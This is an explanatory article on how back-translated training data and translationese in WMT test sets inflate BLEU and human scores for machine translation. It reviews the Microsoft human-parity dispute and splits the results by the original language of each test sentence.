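# Translationese and inflated evaluation scores from back-translated training data

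## Back-translation, translated text and the BLEU score

Back-translation creates extra training data for machine translation. A second system translates ordinary text in the target language back into the source language, and the main system trains on the resulting pairs. By 2018 top-ranked systems in the field's main annual competition relied on it. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) compared systems trained with and without back-translated text in four translation directions. They divided the test sentences into two halves by the language in which each sentence was first written. Back-translation raised BLEU, the standard automatic score, by between 5.7 and 10.1 points on one half but brought no overall improvement on the other. Professional translators who rated the same output preferred the systems trained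 with back-translation on both halves.

### Training pairs from text in one language

A neural translation system learns from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, and parallel text is scarce. For English and German, the 2015 edition of WMT (the yearly workshop, later conference, whose shared tasks serve as the common benchmark) supplied about 4.2 million sentence pairs. Its stock of German news without translations ran to 160 million sentences. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, put that second pile to use in neural systems, four years after Bojar and Tamchyna had tried the idea on an older, phrase-based kind. To build an English-to-German system, the steps are:

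1. Train a system in the opposite direction, German to English, on the human-made pairs.
2. Translate German news sentences into English with it. Sennrich and colleagues did this for a random 3.6 million sentences, which took about a week on one graphics card.
3. Mix the new pairs, machine-made English with human-written German, into the human-made ones.
4. Train the English-to-German system on the mixture.

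This original version does not mark the synthetic pairs for the final system. Only the input side of those pairs is machine-made, so the system still learns to produce German from text that people wrote. Sennrich and colleagues also tried a variant that needed less computation, in which a dummy word stood in for the missing English. It gained 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU for a single system, compared with 2.8 to 2.9 for back-translation, and with too many dummy examples the network began to lose its dependence on the source sentence.

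Machine-translated source sentences can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful for training. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), which applied the method to as many as 226 million German sentences, includes an example. In the German, certain competing ideas of fairness underlie more than the political debate. The reverse system's most probable English translation has "not solely based on the political debate", which reverses the relation. When the system used sampling, drawing words at random according to their probabilities, the English began with a "Mr President" that is not in the German (probably a relic of the European Parliament proceedings in the training data). Yet sampled sources produced better final systems, which averaged 33.5 BLEU over five test sets, compared with 31.8 with the most probable translations and 31.0 with no synthetic data.

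*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* argues that the most probable translations are too regular to teach a model much. Under a language model trained on human text, their perplexity (lower means more predictable) was 72, slightly below the 75 for human sentences, while sampled sentences had a perplexity of 500.

In forward translation, a system translates natural source-language text into the target language, which gives pairs with a natural source and a synthetic target. The final system learns to imitate the target side, including any translation errors in it. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2019) therefore calls these errors intuitively more of a problem than those from back-translation.

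### Translationese

Translationese is the set of systematic differences between translated text and text originally written in the same language. Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, list the features usually attributed to it. Translations tend to be simpler than originals (simplification), more standard in their wording (normalisation) and more explicit (explicitation). They also carry over patterns from the source language (interference).

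In an invented example, a German news report begins *In der Nacht zum Sonntag kam es in einem Kölner Lagerhaus zu einem Brand.* A careful translator might write "In the night from Saturday to Sunday there was a fire in a Cologne warehouse." An English reporter with the same facts would more likely write "A fire broke out in a Cologne warehouse on Saturday night." The translator's sentence is correct, but it opens with the time because the German does (interference), names two days where the German names one (explicitation), and uses "there was", which is plainer than "broke out" (simplification).

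One such sentence is weak evidence of translation, since an English reporter could have written the first version too. The pattern appears in how often such wording occurs. In the slides for their talk, Zhang and Toral follow the linguist Martin Gellerstam, who in 1986 treated the differences as statistical rather than as a sign of poor translation. People find translationese hard to spot, but machine classifiers identify it reliably, according to work from 2010 onwards cited by Bogoychev and Sennrich. Their own neural network could reliably tell original from translated French when given whole documents.

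Burlot and Yvon (2018), as summarised by Bogoychev and Sennrich, found that automatic translations are simpler than natural parallel text and more monotonic, meaning that they keep closer to the word order of the original. The synthetic source sentences in back-translated data thus resemble human translations in at least two ways.

Researchers already knew by then that translation direction matters in training data. In 2009, Kurokawa and colleagues had found that French-to-English statistical systems did better when trained on French originals and their English translations than on English originals and their French translations. Translation direction in test data had received much less attention.

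### How BLEU scores a translation

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced BLEU in 2002. It measures how much of a system's output also appears, word for word, in a human reference translation. The units are n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, with *n* from 1 to 4. For each length, the precision pₙ is the number of n-grams in the output that match the reference, divided by the number of n-grams in the output. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so a system cannot score by writing "the the the". The four precisions combine as a geometric mean:

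BLEU = BP × exp( ¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) )

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it a system could get high precision by putting out only the few words it was sure of. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, then

BP = 1 when c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. For a whole test set, the standard procedure is to add up the matches and lengths over all sentences, then apply the formula once. The calculation does not use the source sentence, and it reflects meaning only to the extent that shared wording is a sign of it.

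Now suppose that the reference for the Cologne fire is the translator's sentence, 15 words long, and that two systems offer these translations:

- Literal: "During the night from Saturday to Sunday there was a fire in a Cologne warehouse."
- Idiomatic: "A fire broke out in a Cologne warehouse on Saturday night."

Both report the same event correctly, and most English readers would probably find the second more natural. Leaving capitals and punctuation aside, the counts are:

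| | Literal | Idiomatic |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 15 | 11 |
| Matching single words | 14 of 15 | 8 of 11 |
| Matching 2-grams | 13 of 14 | 4 of 10 |
| Matching 3-grams | 12 of 13 | 2 of 9 |
| Matching 4-grams | 11 of 12 | 1 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.70 |
| BLEU | 92.5 | 20.8 |

The idiomatic version scores lower because it shares few word sequences with the reference and because English can say the same thing in fewer words, which BLEU penalizes. If the reference instead comes from an English newsroom and reads "Fire broke out in a Cologne warehouse on Saturday night", the idiomatic version scores 89.3 and the literal one 18.9. Single sentences give exaggerated differences, and much of the effect averages out over a few thousand of them. A consistent bias in the references does not average out. If the references are all translations, with the habits of translations, a system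 that writes like a translator gets matches that an equally accurate but more natural system misses.

### The pooled WMT test sets

Whether a test's references are translations depends on how the test was built. Up to 2013, the WMT organisers took roughly 500 news sentences from each of six languages and had every sentence translated into the other five. Most sentences in a French-to-English test were therefore first written in a third language, and both the source and the reference were translations. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck et al., 2014) reports that people had begun to question whether text first written in Czech was a good test of French-to-English translation, and it cites the literature on translationese. The organisers therefore changed their method. For each language pair, they had about 1,500 sentences from English-language news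 translated into the partner language, did the reverse with about 1,500 sentences from news in the partner language, and combined the two sets. Four of the five language pairs ended up with 3,003 sentences, and English–Hindi had 2,507.

The change removed the third languages, but one side of every pair was still a translation, and which side it was now varied from sentence to sentence. The organisers used the same pool for both English to German and German to English, which halved the cost of making test sets, as Zhang and Toral note.

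WMT kept this method through 2018, though the test sets varied in size. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) describes it in the same words, but its table lists only 1,370 sentences for Finnish and 2,818 for Russian. The French set that year came from reader comments in the *Guardian* and *Le Monde*. The 2017 Chinese–English set, which was central to much of the later argument, had 1,000 sentences of Chinese origin and 1,001 of English origin. WMT's 2020 task page describes all its test sets through 2018 as a 50-50 mixture, but this is true only from 2014 on.

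The translators' instructions matter for reading the scores. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) note in a footnote to *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* that the agency that produced the Czech and German sets kept one translated segment for each original segment and aimed "for literal translation where possible". For those languages, then, the literal reference in the Cologne example is close to what the organisers asked for.

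The two halves of a pool differ in subject matter as well as in who translated what. The German articles of 2014 include 29 from the *Schwarzwälder Bote* and 17 from the *Südkurier*, both regional papers from south-west Germany, while the largest single supplier on the English side was an Australian news site. A difference in scores between the halves therefore need not come from translationese.

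The test files labelled every document with its original language ("origlang"), so anyone could have computed separate scores for each original language from 2014 onwards, but the headline BLEU score covered the whole pool. Sennrich and colleagues reported their English-to-German gains of 2.8 and 2.9 points on the pooled sets of 2014 and 2015, so readers cannot tell from those figures which sentences improved.

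Edunov and colleagues use this notation for the two kinds of test pair. X stands for sentences originally written in the source language, and Y for sentences originally written in the target language. A star marks a human translation, so Y* is the translation of X into the target language, and X* is the translation of Y into the source language.

| | Input to the system | Reference | Names in the literature |
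|---|---|---|---|
| Source-original half | X, natural text | Y*, a translation | direct, original, forward |
| Target-original half | X*, a translation | Y, natural text | reverse |

Whether a sentence is source-original or target-original depends on the translation direction. A line from the *Guardian* falls in the source-original half when the task is English to German, and in the target-original half when it is German to English. People mostly want translation systems for source-original text, which was written in a language they cannot read. The reference for such text has to be a translation, because no natural target-language version exists.

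A back-translated training pair has machine-translated source text and naturally written target text, so it has the same form as the pair (X*, Y). BLEU rose by up to ten points on the half of the test set that resembled this new training data.

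## Scores on test sentences that were already translations

Human judges usually give machine translation higher marks when the source sentence is itself a translation. Researchers have found this pattern in nearly every system they have checked. They began to study it closely in 2018, during a dispute over a Microsoft system.

### The claim of human parity

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their Chinese-to-English system had reached "human parity" on news text, meaning that people's ratings of its output did not differ significantly from their ratings of human translations. They used WMT's 2017 Chinese–English test set, in which half the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Because the researchers doubted the quality of WMT's English references, they had all the Chinese sentences translated again. For the English-origin half, translators therefore turned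 a Chinese translation back into English without seeing the original.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) follow one headline from English into Chinese and back. The original was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover". WMT's Chinese version had a grammatical error that implied the loft was carrying out the makeover. Microsoft's human translator rendered this as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", while Microsoft's system produced a sentence in which the loft underwent "a comfortable makeover". Two professional translators compared both translations with the Chinese and preferred the system's.

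For their own evaluation, Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers to rank three English translations of each Chinese sentence: Microsoft's human translation, the output of Microsoft's system and the output of Google Translate. The rankers worked through 49 news articles in order, with the previous and next Chinese sentences on screen. The articles contained 299 sentences originally written in Chinese and 204 translated from English, though the translated sentences came from only eight articles. Toral and colleagues converted the resulting 6,675 pairwise comparisons into a score for each of the three translations with TrueSkill, a statistical method for estimating strength from head-to-head results. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On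 sentences translated from English, the system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, which was not a significant difference.

TrueSkill scores are relative, so they cannot show whether the system did better on the English-origin sentences or the human translator did worse. Toral and colleagues therefore went back to Microsoft's data, in which bilingual crowd workers had rated translations from 0 to 100. They fitted a regression that accounted for sentence length and for differences between sentences and between raters. Microsoft's system scored over 6 points higher on English-origin sentences than on Chinese-origin ones, and Google Translate over 10 points higher. The human translation scored only slightly higher on them. On Chinese-origin sentences, the human translation led Microsoft's system by about 5 points. This lead was borderline significant in the model for all sentences (p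 = 0.06) and significant in a model for the Chinese-origin sentences alone.

Simple averages from Microsoft's data, which Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, give separately for each half, have the same shape:

| | Chinese origin | English origin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human translation | 67.1 | 70.0 | +2.9 |
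| Online system's output, corrected by people | 64.1 | 70.3 | +6.2 |
| WMT's English text | 61.1 | 63.0 | +1.9 |
| Microsoft's best system | 64.3 | 73.8 | +9.5 |
| Sogou | 56.2 | 68.8 | +12.6 |
| Online system A | 50.9 | 61.1 | +10.2 |
| Online system B | 48.5 | 60.0 | +11.5 |

In the third row, raters scored WMT's English text in the English-origin half more than ten points below Microsoft's system, even though that text is what the journalists originally wrote. The raters were comparing each candidate with the Chinese, so the original English presumably lost points wherever the Chinese translation had strayed from it.

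Toral and colleagues expected translated Chinese to be easier for a system because translations tend to be simpler than originals. To check this, they calculated the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, so they cut the Chinese-origin half to the length of the English-origin half, about 22,270 words. The ratio was 0.193 for Chinese-origin text and 0.171 for text translated from English, a difference of 13%. This fits the explanation but is fairly weak support for it, because the two halves also differed in article length. In the 49 articles that the judges saw, English-origin articles averaged 25.5 sentences and Chinese-origin articles 7.3. A few long articles will probably repeat more of their vocabulary than many short ones, whether or not they are translations.

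Two years later, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) published the same scores by original language in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. The scores come from the same 6,675 comparisons (Toral co-wrote the paper), so they are not an independent replication. The paper's new evidence covers only text originally written in Chinese. A bilingual co-author checked translations of 150 sentences for errors without knowing which translation was which. The co-author found at least one error in 118 of the system's translations, 81 of those by Microsoft's human translators, and 103 of those by human translators the researchers had hired through another agency.

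The article also shows that translated source text was only one problem with Microsoft's evaluation. When professional translators judged the accuracy of isolated Chinese-origin sentences, they preferred the system in 49.5% of cases and the human translation in 41.4%, a difference that was not significant. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation by 52% to 37%. A study that excluded all translated source sentences could therefore still find parity between human and machine translation if it showed judges one sentence at a time.

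### How many sentences a parity claim needs

Graham and colleagues also objected to the sample size. Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings per system. After removing quality-control items, Graham and colleagues found that the ratings covered only 181 distinct sentences, 92 of them of Chinese origin, with about nine ratings each. A small sample is a particular problem for a parity claim, which depends on not finding a difference, because a small enough study will rarely find one.

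The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. Suppose that human translation is slightly better than a system, so that in a random pairing the system's translation gets the higher rating 44% of the time. In Microsoft's data, the figure for one of its systems was 43.5%. A test on 55 items would detect this difference about 19% of the time. The other 81% of the time it would find a tie, which Microsoft's definition counts as parity. Power would rise to only about 34% with 110 items, which is more than the 92 Chinese-origin sentences in Microsoft's data, and to about 82% with 385 items.

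Graham and colleagues take the figure of 55 from an earlier study by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in which judges compared whole documents. They criticise both that study and the one by Toral and colleagues for not considering power. This criticism gives little reason to doubt their results, because both studies found human translation to be better, and low power casts less doubt on a difference that a study finds than on a failure to find one. Small studies do, however, tend to exaggerate the size of the differences they find. A more direct criticism is that judges who rank translations often disagree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two professionals in the 2018 evaluation reached 0.25 and the non-professionals 0.13.

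Graham and colleagues then repeated the comparison with crowd workers. They used only Chinese-origin text, kept the sentences in their original order, and used a sample large enough for adequate statistical power. The human translation averaged 80.3 over 902 sentences and Microsoft's best system averaged 76.5 over 863, a significant difference. The same workers also rated whole documents, just over a hundred for each translation. The averages were 78.9 and 76.0, which did not differ significantly. The researchers ran this second comparison to show that a sample this small can miss a real difference. They conclude that Microsoft's system did not reach parity with human translation on this test set, but add that the result does not settle the question for machine translation in general.

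### Seventeen translation directions

All of this evidence came from one test set in one direction. Zhang and Toral looked for the same inflation in WMT's official human ratings from 2016 to 2018, which cover 17 directions. For each direction and year, they took the best system and compared its average rating on each half of the test set with its average on the whole set. The best system always scored lower on the source-original half and higher on the target-original half, except for Russian to English in 2018, where its scores on the two halves barely differed.

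The size of the effect varied widely. The best English-to-German system of 2018 scored 85.5 overall, and its scores on the two halves were about 3.8 points apart. The best English-to-Turkish system of 2017 scored 53.4 overall, and its two halves were 25 points apart, though WMT had collected only 2,219 ratings for all eight systems in that direction. Across the directions of 2018, Zhang and Toral found a strong correlation (above 0.75 in absolute value), meaning that the lower the best system's score on source-original text, the more the pooled score tended to exceed it. Some of this correlation is built in, because the source-original score enters both quantities. They found no significant relationship between the size of the effect and how closely related the two languages are. If the pattern is real, pooled scores overstated translation quality most for languages with little training data,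 where systems were weakest.

Inflation changes the order of the systems only if it raises some scores more than others. Zhang and Toral measured the change in order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between the official ranking and a ranking on source-original text alone fell to 0.35 for German to English in 2017 and 0.30 for English to Finnish in 2018. However, most of the systems that changed places were statistically tied, and the two values are 0.94 and 0.97 when tied systems share a rank. A rule-based Russian-to-English system from the company PROMT moved the most, from fifth place in the official 2016 ranking to a shared first on source-original text. Its score rose on that text, while most of its competitors' scores fell.

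Zhang and Toral did not sort the systems by training data. Many WMT entrants in those years used back-translation, which may have caused some of the inflation Zhang and Toral measured.

BLEU scores were less consistent than human ratings. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019), an earlier and longer version of the 2020 paper, compared BLEU on the two halves for WMT systems from 2015 to 2018. On average, BLEU was 10.0 points higher on the target-original half for German to English, but 6.3 points lower for English to German. The two directions share one pool of sentences, and the English-origin sentences scored higher in both.

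Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the two halves differ in content, but they think the comparison is sound enough for human ratings, because both halves are random selections of news articles. Their ratings from 2017 and 2018 are a better argument for the comparison. The target-original half scored higher both for German to English (by 7.7 points) and for English to German (by 6.5), and the averages show the same pattern for all eight language pairs. Each set of articles therefore scored higher when the system received it in translation, whereas English-origin articles would have scored higher in both directions if they were merely easier. This does not prove that the source text is responsible, because the reference also changes with the direction, and WMT's raters mostly judged output against the reference. Separating these causes takes an experiment that holds the content fixed, for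 example by translating the same sentences twice.

To avoid comparing BLEU across different sentences, Graham and colleagues tested whether the two halves separate good systems from bad ones in the same way. For each of 48 competitions, they correlated the systems' BLEU scores on one half with their scores on the other. The correlation was 0.9 or more in 29 competitions and below 0.6 in four. One of those four, Turkish to English in 2018, had a correlation of 0.106, but this figure is unstable because only six systems took part. Human ratings agreed better across the halves. Their correlation was above 0.93 in 24 of 28 competitions, and the lowest was 0.703, in the same Turkish-to-English competition.

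### Test sets since 2019

From 2019 the WMT news task used only test sentences originally written in the source language. Graham and colleagues write that the 2019 version of their analysis prompted the change. In 2018 the best English-to-Czech system had significantly outscored the human reference, but in 2019 human translation significantly outscored the same system. Läubli and colleagues count this reversal as support for their recommendations, but WMT also began showing raters the surrounding document that year, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the change in source sentences alone.

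Recent test sets are quite different from the pools of 2014 to 2018. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with 30 language pairs, whole documents and texts deliberately chosen to be difficult. The 2026 task page (WMT, 2026) lists 23 pairs to be tested "only" in the direction given, and no pair is the reverse of another, so the organisers no longer use one pool for two directions. The page gives no rule about original language. However, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes WMT's test documents as coming from authentic news, social media, literature and speeches. Together with the single direction, this suggests that the source texts are still originally written in the source language.

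Reusing these sets can still put translated text on the source side. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) describes WMT24++, an extension of the 2024 test set, as 960 English segments with human translations into 54 languages. Using it to test translation *into* English makes it a target-original test, because the source sentences are then the translations.

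The reform also did not make the references more natural, since all of them are now translations, whereas only half were before. For 2026, WMT encourages translators to produce references by correcting machine output, and many language pairs will have no human reference.

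## Back-translation gains split by the original language of the test sentence

For systems that already had millions of human-translated sentence pairs, back-translation usually raised BLEU by several points on test sentences originally written in the target language. On those originally written in the source language, BLEU mostly stayed level or fell.

### Four directions, with and without back-translation

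Edunov and colleagues at Facebook compared two systems in each direction between English and German and between English and Russian. Both systems in a direction used the same human-translated pairs. For English to German, these were 5.18 million pairs from WMT 2018, and the back-translated system added 226 million German sentences with English sources that Facebook had generated by sampling. For German to English and both Russian directions, the back-translated systems were Facebook's entries to WMT 2019. These used 26 to 28 million human-translated pairs, including pairs from ParaCrawl, a large collection of translated web text. Their back-translated text came from 424 million English and 76 million Russian news sentences. All the systems were large versions of the Transformer, the usual architecture for machine translation since 2017.

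For each language pair, the researchers took 500 sentences originally written in English and 500 originally written in the other language (German or Russian) from WMT test sets. Professional translators made new translations of them all, one sentence at a time. The table shows BLEU scores without and with back-translation.

| Direction | Source-original half | Target-original half |
|---|---|---|
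| English to German | 33.7 → 32.3 (−1.4) | 31.3 → 38.9 (+7.6) |
| German to English | 40.3 → 38.6 (−1.7) | 43.0 → 48.7 (+5.7) |
| English to Russian | 31.3 → 31.9 (+0.6) | 40.5 → 50.6 (+10.1) |
| Russian to English | 43.8 → 41.2 (−2.6) | 31.8 → 40.3 (+8.5) |

Each set of 500 sentences appears twice in this table, once as input and once as references. For the English sentences from the German test set, back-translation lowered BLEU by 1.4 points when they were the input and raised it by 5.7 when they were the references. The other three sets show the same contrast, so the split cannot come from a group of articles that suit back-translated systems in both directions.

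The losses on the source-original half are much less certain than the gains on the target-original half. When Edunov and colleagues scored the same output against WMT's own reference translations, the four changes in BLEU became +1.2, −1.2, +0.1 and −1.2. For English to German, changing the human references turned a loss into a gain. With only 500 sentences and no significance tests for BLEU, these results support the claim that there was no overall BLEU gain on source-original text, but they are weak evidence of a loss.

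Other automatic scores show the same split. For English to German, the researchers also calculated four alternatives to BLEU. These included TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and BERTScore, which compares words by their neural representations and so can credit synonyms. With back-translation, all four scores were slightly worse on the source-original half and clearly better on the target-original half. These results are not independent confirmations, because all four metrics compare the output with the same reference that BLEU uses.

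### What a pooled score shows

Suppose a test set contains the two English-to-German halves in equal parts. The system without back-translation scores 33.7 and 31.3, which average 32.5. The back-translated system scores 32.3 and 38.9, which average 35.6. On its own, the pooled gain of about 3.1 points would look like a general improvement, even though BLEU fell from 33.7 to 32.3 on the half that represents ordinary use.

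Real pooled gains for such systems are about this size. According to *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, back-translation raised the pooled English-to-German score from 29.4 to 32.7 on the 2017 test set and from 42.4 to 44.9 on the 2018 set.

The average of the two halves' scores only approximates the score on the whole test set, because BLEU is computed from totals over all the sentences. Long sentences therefore count for more, and the brevity penalty depends on the total length. For example, suppose a system's n-gram precisions would give it a BLEU score of 45 on either half before any brevity penalty. If its output is 10% shorter than the reference on one half and 10% longer on the other, the halves score 40.3 and 45, which average 42.6. The pooled score is 45, because the lengths balance over the whole set and no penalty applies.

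In practice, a pooled score can even be higher than the score on either half. *Text Style Transfer Back-Translation* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports separate scores for the two halves of the 2018 English-to-German test set. Without back-translation, the system scored 46.3 on the source-original half, 34.9 on the target-original half and 42.2 on the whole set. With it, the scores were 41.8, 42.6 and 42.7. Back-translation thus lowered the source-original score by 4.5 and raised the target-original score by 7.7, while the pooled score rose by 0.5.

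Pooling the two halves also affects how systems rank. Edunov and colleagues report BLEU scores on each half of the test set for 16 English-to-German systems from WMT 2018. Facebook's entry, which relied on large-scale back-translation, scored 45.8 on the source-original half and 46.1 on the target-original half, while Microsoft's scored 52.5 and 41.6. By BLEU, Facebook's system ranked tenth on source-original text, first on target-original text (four points ahead of the next system), and sixth overall.

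Facebook's entry was the only one of the 16 to score higher on the target-original half. The reverse was usual because, as Graham and colleagues had found, the English-origin sentences in these test sets tend to get higher BLEU in both directions. The entries came from different teams and differed in many ways besides back-translation, so this list is weaker evidence than the paired comparison, but it does show that the split was large enough to change the rankings in a real competition.

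### Results across ten years of test sets

Edunov and colleagues tested 500 sentences per half. In *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) used most of the WMT test sets from 2010 to 2019 for English and German, and from 2008 to 2015 for English and French, in both directions. They trained smaller Transformers on 5.2 million human-translated sentence pairs for German and 32.8 million for French. They then added 25 million back-translated sentences, using the most probable translation as the synthetic source. They also trained systems with a special token on the synthetic sentences, but the results here are for systems without it.

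On source-original text, BLEU fell in all 32 comparisons. The average loss was 1.5 points for German to English, 3.9 for English to German, 4.6 for French to English and 6.5 for English to French. The largest single loss was 12.1 points, from 38.2 to 26.1, for English to French on the 2014 test set.

Marie and colleagues put every sentence not originally in the source language into one group. In the test sets from 2014 onwards, this group is the target-original half. BLEU rose on that half in all 12 comparisons, by between 1.9 and 10.4 points, with the largest gain for German to English in 2018. In the test sets up to 2013, BLEU rose for the group in only nine of 18 comparisons, with changes from −1.7 to +2.5 points.

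Marie and colleagues suggest that the translationese in the test sets may have varied from year to year. A simpler explanation is that most of these earlier sentences came from third languages, so their references were also translations. Results from Bogoychev and Sennrich support this. When they removed the third-language sentences from the French-to-English test sets of 2008 to 2013, back-translation raised BLEU on the target-original half by 2.5 to 6.0 points in every year. Marie and colleagues kept those sentences, and their BLEU changes for French to English up to 2012 were between −1.6 and +0.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained different systems, but the difference is large and consistent.

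The results also show that a pooled score can move in any direction:

| Test set | Source-original | Target-original | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 2018 | −1.0 | +10.4 | +4.6 |
| French to English, 2015 | −3.1 | +3.5 | 0.0 |
| English to French, 2014 | −12.1 | +6.1 | −3.1 |

When Marie and colleagues increased the back-translated data to 150 million sentences (76.6 million for English to French), average losses grew in three of the four directions and stayed about the same for English to German. The largest loss grew from 12.1 to 17.6 points, while the largest gain barely changed, at 10.5 points.

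These losses are much larger than those Edunov and colleagues found, probably partly because the synthetic sentences were made differently. Wei and colleagues tried several ways of making them for English to German, with otherwise similar systems. The table gives average BLEU over the 2014 to 2018 test sets. In the "noise" version, a program randomly deletes some words of the synthetic source, replaces others with a filler and swaps nearby words.

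| Synthetic source sentences | Source-original | Target-original | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 28.9 | 32.9 |
| Most probable translation | 28.5 | 36.4 | 32.1 |
| Sampled translation | 32.7 | 40.2 | 36.0 |
| Most probable translation with noise | 36.2 | 36.4 | 36.6 |

Using the most probable translations, as Marie and colleagues did, lowered scores on source-original text by 6.7 points. Sampled translations, which Edunov and colleagues used for English to German, lowered them by 2.5 points, while adding noise raised them by a point. Back-translation therefore doesn't always lower scores on source-original text, even for a language with plenty of parallel text. Scores on target-original text rose by at least 7.5 points in all three versions, far more than any gain on source-original text.

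### The reverse pattern with forward translation

Forward-translated pairs resemble the source-original half of the test set, just as back-translated pairs resemble the target-original half. If this resemblance affects BLEU, forward translation should raise BLEU on the source-original half.

Bogoychev and Sennrich tested this for French to English. They started with 35.8 million human-translated pairs and added either 49.8 million back-translated English sentences or 46.1 million forward-translated French ones. They made each synthetic set twice by sampling, once with a Transformer and once with a recurrent network, an older architecture. The final system was always a Transformer. These are the average changes in BLEU over the six test sets from 2008 to 2013:

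| Added data and the system that made it | Source-original | Target-original | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, recurrent network | −1.2 | +4.3 | +1.4 |
| Back-translation, Transformer | −2.3 | +4.3 | +1.0 |
| Forward translation, recurrent network | +0.7 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Forward translation, Transformer | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

The effects in the third row are opposite in sign to those of back-translation and much smaller. Forward translations from the recurrent network raised BLEU on source-original text in five of the six years, by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while those from the Transformer raised it in only two. This may be because the final system learns to imitate these translations, and the recurrent network was about one BLEU point better than the Transformer at translating French into English.

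Back-translation scores clearly higher in the pooled column, in line with an earlier comparison by Burlot and Yvon. A researcher who chose a method by pooled BLEU would have dropped forward translation, even though it had a higher BLEU score than back-translation on the sentences that people need translated.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Language Coverage Bias for Neural Machine Translation*, later tested both methods on the WMT 2020 test sets, which are all source-original. For each language, they had between 13 and 41 million human-translated pairs and added the same number of synthetic pairs made from English news. Forward translation raised BLEU by 1.9 points for English to Chinese, 1.0 for English to Japanese and 0.5 for English to German. Back-translation changed it by +0.5 for Chinese to English, +0.3 for Japanese to English and −3.3 for German to English. Because they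 made the synthetic pairs only from English text, they could test only one method in each direction. Back-translation commonly lowers scores on source-original text, but the small gains for Chinese and Japanese show that it does not always do so, even without noise in the synthetic sentences.

### Systems with little parallel text

All the results so far come from systems trained on millions of human-translated pairs. Marie and colleagues also trained new systems on only 200,000 random pairs from their German and French data, then used these systems to back-translate a million sentences. BLEU then rose on both groups of sentences in every test set, by 0.7 to 12.4 points on source-original text and by 2.1 to 21.1 points on the rest.

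The target-original half still gained more in all 12 comparisons from 2014 onwards. For German to English in 2018, for example, it gained 21.1 points, while the source-original half gained 10.7. Since the languages were the same as before, the change from losses to gains on source-original text must come from the amount of training data.

Bogoychev and Sennrich tested two languages between these extremes, with 0.9 million human-translated sentence pairs for Estonian to English and 3.1 million for Finnish to English. The next table compares their results with others, ordered by the amount of parallel text. A Transformer generated the synthetic sentences in every row, and the figure is an average where the researchers used several test sets.

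| Direction | Human-translated pairs | Source-original | Target-original | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.2 million | +8.6 | +16.2 | Marie and colleagues, 2014–2018 |
| English to Romanian | 0.6 million | +0.2 | +7.2 | Wei and colleagues, 2016 |
| Estonian to English | 0.9 million | +2.1 | +7.4 | Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2018 |
| Finnish to English | 3.1 million | −1.5 | +6.7 | Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2015–2017 |
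| German to English | 5.2 million | −1.6 | +7.6 | Marie and colleagues, 2014–2018 |
| Chinese to English | 19.1 million | −0.1 | +4.8 | Wei and colleagues, 2017–2019 |
| French to English | 35.8 million | −2.3 | +4.3 | Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2008–2013 |

The target-original half gained more in every row. The source-original half gained in the three rows with fewer than a million pairs and lost in the four rows with more than three million. The rows differ in languages, test sets and models, so we can't determine a precise threshold from the table. The Romanian result shows that a small training set does not guarantee a worthwhile gain on source-original text.

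The Finnish row leaves out the 2018 test set because its published figures probably contain an error. The system without synthetic data scores 18.3 on the full set but 19.4 and 22.1 on its two halves. Sentence lengths could in principle put the full-set score below both of the others, but hardly by this much.

For Estonian, back-translation was better than forward translation even on the source-original half of the test set, where forward translation had been ahead for French. On that half of the 2018 test set, the system without synthetic data scored 19.4, the one with forward translations from the Transformer 20.8, and the one with back-translations 21.5. The quality of the synthetic text also mattered a good deal. The recurrent network reached only 12 BLEU when translating English into Estonian, compared with 18 for the Transformer, and its back-translations lowered the source-original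 score to 17.9. For Finnish, forward translations from the Transformer changed the source-original score by at most 0.2 points in any year from 2015 to 2017.

Researchers still find back-translation useful where parallel text is scarce. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose, three-billion-parameter language model to translate between English and either Odia or Swahili. For each language, they had 1,000 human-translated pairs and added 40,000 sentences in English and 40,000 in the other language for the model to back-translate during training.

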